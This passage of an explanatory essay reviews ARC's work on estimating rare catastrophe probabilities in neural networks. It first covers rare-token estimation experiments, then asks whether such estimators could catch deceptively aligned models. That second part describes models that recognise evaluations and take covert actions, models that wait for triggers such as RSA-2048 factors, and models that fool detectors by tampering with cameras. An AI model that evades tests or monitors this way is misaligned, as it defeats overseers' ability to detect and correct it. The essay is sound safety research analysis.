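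*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* makes a broader conjecture about matching any estimation procedure, which would also cover procedures that never search for an input. That standard would be much more useful for rare events, but the evidence for the conjecture so far comes from simple cases.

### Rare events in random networks

One of those cases tests rare events directly. Wilson Wu and colleagues took random networks with four hidden layers of width 256 and replaced the last ReLU in each with a threshold function, which returns 1 if its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output is the probability that this input exceeds 3. That probability varies with the weights, so they could group the results by powers of ten.

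Monte Carlo sampling with N = 5,695 samples used a similar number of operations to third-order cumulant propagation. For probabilities around 1.8 × 10⁻⁶, 100 times lower than 1/N, cumulant propagation had a relative error of under 30%. Sampling has a relative error of about 1,000% at that probability and would need more than six million samples to reduce it to 30%.

The other baselines were stronger than plain sampling:

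- **Normal extrapolation** used samples to estimate the mean and variance of the threshold's input, then calculated how often a normal variable with those values would exceed 3.
- **Cumulant extrapolation** also used samples to estimate the third cumulant, which measures skew.
- **Zero** always returned 0.

For probabilities below 1/N, cumulant propagation did best, followed by cumulant extrapolation, normal extrapolation, always answering 0, and plain sampling. Cumulant propagation remained the best method until the probabilities fell to about 2 × 10⁻⁸, nearly 10,000 times lower than 1/N. Below that, no method was clearly better than always answering 0.

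A calculation for a single neuron shows why skew matters and why the method fails far into the tail. A standard normal variable exceeds 3 with probability 0.135%. For a variable with the same mean and variance but a third cumulant of 0.1, the third-order correction raises this to 0.194%, an increase of 44%. The probability of exceeding 5 is about 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ without skew, and the same correction triples it. If the third cumulant is −0.1, the correction subtracts more than the original probability, so the formula returns a negative number. This far into the tail, the higher-order terms the method drops are as important as the ones it keeps.

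This is the clearest evidence for ARC's reply, because a method designed to match sampling on average outputs had a larger advantage on rare ones. But the rare events in these networks arise by chance from random weights. The pre-activations are close to normal, so a modest correction for skew approximates their tails well. A trained network could contain a mechanism that switches on only in unusual cases, and its means, covariances and skew might not reveal it.

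### Rare words in language models

Wu and Hilton ran the main test on trained models, using three small transformers (the kind of network behind modern language models) trained on web text and computer code. The models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predict the next token from a vocabulary of 48,262. The study estimated the probability that a particular token would get the highest score.

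The inputs came from eight artificial distributions, including strings of hexadecimal characters, Python code ending in a colon, English words, Spanish words, and "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" followed by capital letters. Each position was drawn independently. To estimate the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) inputs from each distribution. They then picked up to 256 tokens per distribution with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. A token at the bottom of this range appeared only about four times, so its estimated probability could easily be wrong by half.

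Each method could run the model about N = 2¹⁶ (65,536) times. Every probability in the test was below 1/N, which is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, so an estimator that always answered 0 would have met the sampling standard on all of them.

Two of the methods used importance sampling. The first, ITGIS, uses gradients to find tokens that tend to increase the target's score, and raises their probability. It chooses the token at each position independently, so it can't favour a combination of tokens, such as the last two being the same. The second, MHIS, can favour combinations. It takes a random walk through possible inputs, changing one token at a time and favouring changes that raise the target's score. Wu and Hilton adapted it from a program that searches for jailbreak prompts.

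The other two methods used activation extrapolation, which fits a probability distribution to the model's internal values on ordinary inputs and calculates how often the event would occur under that distribution. The simpler method, GLD, treats the gap between the target's score and the highest score as normally distributed.

The other, QLD, splits the model's final activations into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent. This lets it combine the first part from any input with the second part from any other, so 65,536 real inputs give about 4.3 billion combinations. If both parts contribute equally to an event with probability p, QLD needs only about 1/√p samples, or 10,000 when p is 10⁻⁸. If only one part matters, QLD has no advantage over plain sampling.

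### How the methods compared

Squared error would have been a poor way to score these estimates. A 10% error on a probability of 10⁻⁵ gives a squared error a million times larger than missing a probability of 10⁻⁹ altogether. Wu and Hilton therefore used the Itakura–Saito loss, which depends only on the ratio r of the true probability to the estimate:

loss = r − ln r − 1.

A correct estimate has a loss of 0. An estimate that is ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, and one that is ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, so the measure punishes underestimates much more. The average losses were:

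| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant (equivalent to plain sampling) | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GLD (activation extrapolation) | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD (activation extrapolation) | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS (importance sampling) | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS (importance sampling) | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

On average, importance sampling beat activation extrapolation, and both beat plain sampling, though GLD, one of the two activation extrapolation methods, did so only barely. The order varied between distributions. For example, QLD, the other extrapolation method, did better than both importance sampling methods on Spanish text with the one-layer model.

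None of the methods was very accurate. MHIS's loss of 1.48 on the largest model is the same as if every estimate were about 11 times too high, or every estimate nearly 4 times too low. Estimates this rough may be enough to tell a probability of 10⁻⁹ from one of 10⁻⁵, but they would be a poor basis for choosing between two similar models.

Most of the methods also got worse as the models got deeper. Wu and Hilton think ITGIS got worse because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens. QLD improved when they gave it many more samples, but its loss levelled off above that of importance sampling. They concluded that its main problem was the independence assumption, since more samples would have fixed the others.

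The Alignment Research Center (ARC) still prefers to work on activation extrapolation because of cases like hash functions. In one ARC example, a model outputs the 256-bit SHA-256 hash of its input. Importance sampling would find no inputs that produce a chosen output, so it would return a probability of 0, whereas treating the hash as random gives 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻⁷⁷. Training a model to reduce an importance-sampling estimate also amounts to adversarial training on the inputs found, while reducing an activation-extrapolation estimate needs no such inputs.

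The test was much simpler than the problem that motivates it. Wu and Hilton note that developers could filter out a single dangerous token, whereas the behaviour they worry about would probably involve long outputs or a series of actions in the world. The words in real requests also depend on one another, unlike those in the test inputs.

### What has followed

Parulekar and Liu repeated the test in 2026 and found that the methods' ranking depends on how their estimates are scored. Importance sampling often returned exactly 0 for the rarest tokens, which would make the Itakura–Saito loss infinite. Wu and Hilton had avoided this by fitting a formula to each method's estimates, which replaced the zeros with a small positive number. But fitting it requires the true probabilities, which a developer would not have.

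Parulekar and Liu also introduced a new estimator, GA-AMLS, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. A probability of 10⁻⁹, for example, is the product of nine steps with a probability of 1/10 each. The method works as follows:

1. Fit a distribution to the model's final activations and draw a large set of artificial activations from it.
2. Score each one by how close the target token is to being the model's top choice.
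3. Discard those below a threshold, record the fraction that remain, and replace the discarded ones with copies of the survivors.
4. Move the copies around at random, guided by the fitted distribution, without letting any fall below the threshold.
5. Raise the threshold and repeat until the target token wins, then multiply the recorded fractions.

Under losses that treat overestimates and underestimates about equally, GA-AMLS did better than the earlier methods on the one-layer and four-layer models, and about as well as QLD on the two-layer model. Under losses that penalize underestimates heavily, QLD did better than GA-AMLS because QLD tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu suggest that a cautious safety audit might prefer this bias. However, a method that overestimates for every model may not help a developer decide which one to release.

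GA-AMLS does not need to find a triggering input, but its estimate depends on the fitted distribution. Parulekar and Liu traced some of its worst underestimates to this distribution, whose tails did not match those of the real activations, and more computation would not have corrected these errors.

Other work studies whole responses instead of single tokens. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) presents a method for estimating how often a model gives a harmful response to a fixed prompt when its output is sampled at random. The method uses activation steering, which changes the model's internal values as it runs, to make harmful responses more frequent, and then corrects for this change with importance sampling. According to Parulekar and Liu, this takes far fewer samples than plain Monte Carlo.

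They also describe two related approaches. Dorman and colleagues (2026) use random walks through complete responses to reach rare ones. Jones and colleagues (2025) measure how likely each prompt in a small test set is to produce a harmful response, then use extreme value statistics to forecast the worst cases among the far larger number of prompts a model will receive after release. This forecast assumes that the untested prompts follow the same pattern as the tested ones, an assumption ARC wants a mechanistic estimator to avoid.

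## Would the gradient-descent standard catch a model that intends harm?

An estimator can use everything that training built into a model and still give an estimate far from the true catastrophe probability p. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) only needs the estimator to distinguish deceptively aligned models, which sometimes decide to cause a catastrophe, from benign ones, which cause one only by accident.

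### How large can the errors be?

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that p is 10⁻¹⁵ for the benign model and 10⁻¹⁰ for the deceptive one.

| Largest error in either direction | Estimates for the benign model | Estimates for the deceptive model | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 100 | 10⁻¹⁷ to 10⁻¹³ | 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁸ | None |
| Factor of 1,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻¹² | 10⁻¹³ to 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻¹³ to 10⁻¹² |

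If one probability is R times the other, the two sets of estimates cannot overlap as long as every error is below a factor of √R, which is about 316 here. A developer with only one model to judge also needs a cut-off, such as 3 × 10⁻¹³, and setting it requires some idea of how often benign models have accidents. ARC hopes to avoid this, because an estimator might directly detect that a model would act deliberately under some conditions.

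The Alignment Research Center gives an example of how unlikely an accidental catastrophe could be. Suppose the catastrophe detector C flags an action only if 20 of its features are extreme at once, and each is extreme in one action out of 100. If the features are independent, p is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. A deceptive model makes all 20 features extreme together whenever it decides to cause a catastrophe, so its p is about the probability that it makes that decision.

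But an estimator that treats the features as independent will return 10⁻⁴⁰ for the deceptive model too. If the true p is 10⁻¹⁰, the estimate is too low by a factor of 10³⁰. A commenter on the Alignment Research Center's post argued that a cautious model might run N separate checks before it acts, and that an estimator that misses their common cause will underestimate the risk by a factor that grows exponentially with N. The commenter expected this pattern to be common, because networks often combine several pieces of evidence to infer their shared cause.

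An estimator can also overestimate p if it can't tell real bioweapon instructions from fake ones, because a model might invent fake ones for a science-fiction story but never give real ones. The separation argument allows for errors of a fixed size, but these errors vary in size between models, and the underestimates are worst for models that plan.

ARC replied by appealing to the gradient-descent standard, under which the estimator should track the correlations inside the model that training selected and treat those left to chance as random. If training produced a decision that controls all 20 features, an estimator that met the standard would account for that connection. In the same exchange, ARC agreed that it was "not that likely" that everything would work out as hoped.

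The commenter also asked why these estimates should be better than the guarantees that researchers already compute for networks. One such technique, interval propagation, computes a range of possible values for each neuron, layer by layer. The ranges are always valid but quickly become too wide to be useful. For example, if x lies between 0 and 1, the technique puts x − x between −1 and 1, although the answer is always 0. ARC replied that it wants a best guess, which can stay narrow because it doesn't need a proof. It conceded that this makes it harder to know whether an estimate is reasonable.

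### Could ordinary tests separate the two models?

A deceptive model that recognises a test can behave well until the test is over, so developers may need such an estimator to catch it. Needham, Edkins, Pimpale and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Both did better on transcripts of agents carrying out tasks than on ordinary chats.

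Recognising a test can also change what a model does. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya, Balesni and colleagues (2025) measured covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. Extra training reduced the rate of these actions in OpenAI's o3 from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test, and experiments showed that they took fewer covert actions when they believed they were being tested. The team could not rule out that test recognition explained part of the improvement. By 2026 Christiano took for granted that AI systems know when someone is evaluating them.

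This shows that a low failure rate in tests may not carry over to real use, but not that current models are waiting for a chance to cause a catastrophe. A deceptive model that recognised tests only as well as Gemini does would mistake many of them for real use, so testers would catch it with a modest number of samples. The separation argument matters for a model that makes this mistake once in 10¹⁰ tests.

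The Alignment Research Center notes that a model could also evade sampling without recognising tests, by acting catastrophically at a constant, very low rate. If it did so on one request in 10¹⁰, a hundred million test requests would have a 1% chance of catching it. After release, at a billion requests a day, it would act catastrophically about once every ten days.

### Harms that the detector can't recognise

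The estimator measures how often the detector C returns 1, which is the true catastrophe rate only if C recognises catastrophes. The weaker, trusted model that ARC would use as C could run its own experiments and flag anything it didn't understand. Even so, the stronger model M might be able to cause harm in a way that C mistakes for a harmless action.

The Alignment Research Center worries more about a detector that has no chance of recognising some catastrophes than about one that misses most of them. For example, an AI system guarding a diamond in a vault might be skilled at tampering with the cameras but still make a mistake once in a trillion attempts, and an estimator could detect that tiny probability.

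However, the remaining signal has to be stronger than the signal from accidents. Suppose C recognises only one in a million of the deceptive model's catastrophes, so the rate at which it flags that model falls from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻¹⁶. The benign model doesn't disguise its accidents, so C may recognise nearly all of them. The benign model's rate would then stay close to 10⁻¹⁵, making it look about ten times more dangerous than the deceptive one.

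If M knows of a harm that C never recognises, the measured rate can be zero, and a more accurate estimator won't help. ARC's answer is mechanistic anomaly detection, which tries to distinguish actions that look harmless because they are harmless from actions that M chose because they would look harmless. The Alignment Research Center outlines the plan:

1. Make C robust enough that M can fool it only on purpose.
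2. Build an explanation of why C normally returns 0 on the training distribution.
3. Use the explanation to build an anomaly detector A, which returns 1 when C returns 0 for an unusual reason.
4. Train M to lower the average of max{C, A}, so that M has to look harmless for the usual reason.

Matolcsi examines this plan in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) and doubts that anyone can define "the usual reason" well enough. Suppose a thief attacks the vault with nanobots, and the guarding system saves the diamond by building nanobots of its own. The diamond is then safe for a reason that never appeared in training, so A might raise a false alarm. A broader definition of "usual" could miss the deceptive model, which behaved well in training because that helped it gain power and may attack later for the same reason.

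ARC proposes to tell tampering from harmless novelty by deleting some of the actions and checking whether the cameras still agree, since incomplete tampering tends to look inconsistent. If we delete half of an honest guard's actions, the cameras may show an empty vault, but they will agree. If we delete half of a tamperer's actions, one camera may show the diamond and another an empty vault. Matolcsi replies that an honest guard might be defending the cameras against a thief who is tampering with them. If we delete half of that guard's actions, the cameras will disagree too, so the test would flag honest work. He writes that ARC has no solution to this case.

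Winer writes in his overview for the Alignment Research Center (ARC) that nobody has turned anomaly detection into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that he can't begin to explain how it would work. Some of his colleagues are more optimistic, but the work is mostly on hold. ARC thinks it is more likely to fail at the estimation problem, so it has not prioritised detectors. That may be right, but the plan still has no worked-out method for dealing with the most capable deceivers.

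### Triggers that testers can't produce

The separation argument also assumes that the deceptive model sometimes mistakes a test for a real opportunity. In an example from Paul Christiano, a model waits for the factors of RSA-2048. That model might never make this mistake, because it can check proposed factors by multiplying them.

If RSA-2048 is the product of two 1,024-bit primes, a random 1,024-bit number has about a 2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ chance of being one of them. Multiplication is exact, so on any distribution testers could sample, p for this model may be hundreds of orders of magnitude below the benign model's 10⁻¹⁵. In his post on estimating low probabilities, Matolcsi argues that even a perfect estimator would return an astronomically small number, and that training against it would have no effect because the signal would be lost in noise. Hilton, responding to *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*,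 named this as one of the objections that concerned him most.

Hilton suggested that testers could describe the inputs without producing them, for example by specifying "the distribution of inputs that hash to a long string of zeros". For RSA-2048, they would specify that the input contains the correct factors. Nobody could sample from this distribution, but the estimator could set the result of the model's check to "correct" and estimate what the model does next. The estimate would then be close to 1 instead of 10⁻³⁰⁸.

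Somebody still has to think of the condition that triggers the harm, or an automated search has to find it in the model. The Alignment Research Center mentions a model that predicts some future event from obscure sociological principles and behaves harmfully only once that event occurs. Testers could add random noise to ordinary inputs to cover more cases. With enough noise, every possible input has some probability, including the trigger, but nearly all the inputs are unrealistic and the trigger's probability is negligible.

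ARC therefore wants the estimator to predict future inputs as well as the AI system does. If the model predicts that someone will publish the factors of RSA-2048 within 20 years, the estimator should use that prediction too. This requires more than using the training record, because the model may work out the prediction while it runs.

Matolcsi finds the demand unclear. It could refer to probabilities implicit in the weights, sometimes described as what gradient descent "knows", but after more than a year at ARC he still could not explain what this meant. It could also refer to a probability the model uses when it plans. The task would then be to extract a belief from a model that may conceal it. ARC calls this problem eliciting latent knowledge and was working on it before turning to catastrophe probabilities. Matolcsi doesn't see how calculating with distributions would help, because the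 relevant information is in the one run in which the model makes its plan.

He notes that anomaly detection would not have this problem, since it examines each input when it arrives. It would only have to detect that the model was doing something unusual on the day the factors appeared. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) recommends his criticisms to readers in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*.

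### Real inputs have rare combinations too

For ordinary failures, the inputs that matter are those users will actually send. ARC allows an estimator to learn about these inputs from samples.

Matolcsi shows why this may not be enough. Suppose we discover that a model behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind. Each property appears in two of 10,000 sampled prompts. If the properties are independent, all three occur together with probability (2/10,000)³, or 8 × 10⁻¹². If they always occur together, the probability is 2 × 10⁻⁴, which is 25 million times higher.

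Even if we understood the model perfectly, we would not know how often the three properties occur together, because that depends on people. If the combination is rare, we would need an enormous number of real prompts to measure its frequency. Random sampling has the same problem when we use it to estimate the model's behaviour. A simple description of the data, such as a normal distribution, would let us calculate the frequency of rare combinations from that of common ones, but only if the description were accurate in the tail.

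ARC holds that the estimator doesn't need more information about these relationships than the model has. Matolcsi accepts that this is reasonable for catching a schemer, which has to rely on the information it has. It is much less useful for predicting ordinary misbehaviour. A model generally has no information about how often some unusual prompt will make it misbehave, so an estimator with only as much information as the model may have none either.

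Using a second network to generate realistic inputs from random bits doesn't remove the problem. According to the discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, the second network has to learn from real data, so the same question arises about what it learned.

### A guarantee about the average training run

The train-and-explain version of ARC's conjecture covers only average accuracy over training runs, which is a weak constraint on any single run. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with average a is at least t with probability at most a/t. Suppose we had a much stronger guarantee than ARC's, under which the estimate was wrong by only 0.1 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 1.26. To distinguish 10⁻¹⁵ from 10⁻¹⁰, the error must stay below 2.5 orders of magnitude. Markov's inequality guarantees only that the error reaches that size in at most 0.1/2.5 = 4% of training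 runs.

The guarantee limits only the estimator's average error, so it offers little reassurance if deceptive models are rare. If 1% of runs produce one, the estimator could meet the guarantee while being wrong by ten orders of magnitude on all of those runs, as long as it was exactly right on the rest. For example, it could return 10⁻²⁰ for every deceptive model whose true p is 10⁻¹⁰. Guaranteeing that it misses at most 1% of the deceptive models would require an average error below 0.00025 orders of magnitude, or about 0.06%.

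ARC's actual limit on the squared error is weaker for rare events, because it often allows an estimate of 0. If 1% of models are deceptive, as before, the estimator needs time for about 10¹² runs of the model before the limit ensures that it returns 0 for at most one in 100 of the deceptive ones. Sampling for that long would produce about 100 catastrophes from each deceptive model, so at this accuracy the guarantee adds nothing to sampling.

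The conjecture partly addresses this concern because it covers every training algorithm. One such algorithm could repeat ordinary training until it produces a deceptive model, then return only that model. For this algorithm, the conjecture requires the estimator to be accurate on average over deceptive models alone. But it allows the explaining algorithm to differ from the one used for ordinary training. A developer who ran ordinary training would therefore need to know whether the model was deceptive before knowing which explaining algorithm to use.

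### What happens when training lowers the estimate?

Under ARC's plan, developers would estimate p and also train the model to lower the estimate. Matolcsi considers this a promising form of adversarial training, even with much simpler estimators than ARC wants, but he worries about Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become unreliable when people optimise for it.

Even simple selection can cause serious errors. Suppose 1,000 candidate models have the same true p, and the base-10 logarithm of the estimator's error follows a standard normal distribution, so estimates are typically wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. If we choose the model with the lowest estimate, that estimate will typically be about 1,700 times too low, well beyond the factor of 316 that the illustration allows. The chosen model is no safer than the others. Gradient descent makes many more small choices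 than this, and it can follow the estimator's errors directly.

In theory, the train-and-explain version covers part of this problem. It requires one estimator G that works for every training algorithm T, including one designed to exploit G's errors. If gradient descent produced a dangerous model that looked safe, the training record would include how that happened, and the explanation π should reveal it.

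T would need an up-to-date π at every step to calculate the estimate it is designed to lower. The explaining algorithm E would therefore be part of T, but in the conjecture E is chosen only after T is complete. ARC hopes to build the explanation alongside the model, but the conjecture doesn't cover whether any E would remain accurate while training works against E's explanations.

A commenter on the Alignment Research Center's post observed that the estimator and the detector, C, would both have to withstand optimisation during training. Even with an accurate estimator, M could learn to cause harms that C fails to recognise.

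### Accidents and later knowledge

An estimator that meets the gradient-descent standard may miss a dangerous mechanism that arose by chance, because ARC wants it to track structure that training selected and treat the rest as random.

In the rare case that the random formula with 50 variables and 300 clauses has a solution, for example, the true p is more than 200 times the fair estimate. The estimator still meets the standard, because it was right on average and nothing in the selection process indicated a solution. A correct average might satisfy a company that released thousands of unrelated models, but a company that released only one would still not know whether that model contained the accident.

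Matolcsi gives a more realistic case, in which ChatGPT is prompted with ten randomly chosen English words and the task is to estimate the probability that it writes at least 100 words and ends with "I want to kill you". A story could reach that ending in countless ways, and he thinks a reliable estimate is clearly impossible. ARC could answer that it doesn't need one, because a model that writes that sentence by accident isn't planning to harm anyone.

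This answer is reasonable for a chatbot, but Matolcsi points out that strange behaviour too rare for a red team to find could still be unacceptable in a model that controls critical infrastructure or an autonomous military unit. The separation argument does not cover such accidents.

Winer's plan for the Alignment Research Center covers only the facts that a model learns during training, but a released model may learn more from web pages, tools and notes kept from earlier tasks. For example, it might read about a newly discovered flaw in a power station's software that is in neither the training record nor π.

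One could treat the web page as part of the input and say that D should have included it, but then the problem is again to predict future inputs. In the comments on its post, the Alignment Research Center suggested two ways of handling a tool such as Python. The estimator could replace the tool with the model's own predictions of what the tool will return, or it could learn general regularities about the tool from data. Both seem plausible for a calculator, whose answers are rarely surprising, but less so for a search engine, which people use to find out things they don't expect.

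### Many model calls, or a cheaper monitor?

The estimator has to analyse the detector as well as the model, and the detector may effectively be far larger. A commenter on the Alignment Research Center's post pointed out that a weak model that thinks for a long time adds a huge number of layers to the calculation. A network with 100 layers has 4,950 pairs of layers whose correlations might matter. A detector that runs such a network 10,000 times to write out its reasoning effectively has a million layers and about 500 billion pairs.

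ARC replied that a model's reasoning stays coherent as it gets longer, so something must keep it stable, and the estimator has to capture that stabilizing effect. Another commenter doubted that this would be easy when a model reasons in words. The model picks a single next word at each step, so a small difference in its internal values can change that word and everything after it. Known methods already have trouble at much smaller depths. For example, cumulant propagation did worse than sampling on some random networks with only eight layers.

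The second commenter proposed a simpler approach called trusted monitoring. A weaker model that developers trust would check each output of the stronger model after release and stop anything suspicious. ARC assumes that running the full detector on every output would cost too much, but one quick pass by a weak model could cost less than running the strong model itself. The commenter thought this approach would deal with most of the problems that motivate ARC's estimates.

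A monitor has a large advantage over an estimate made before release, because it runs on the real inputs. It needs no distribution D, so it could respond to the factors of RSA-2048 on the day they appeared, and it could catch accidental harm as well as planned harm. ARC replied that monitoring doesn't produce a model that is unlikely to attempt a catastrophe. In an emergency there may be no safe alternative action, and blocking the model's output could itself be disastrous. The commenter agreed that removing the behaviour in advance would be better in such cases.
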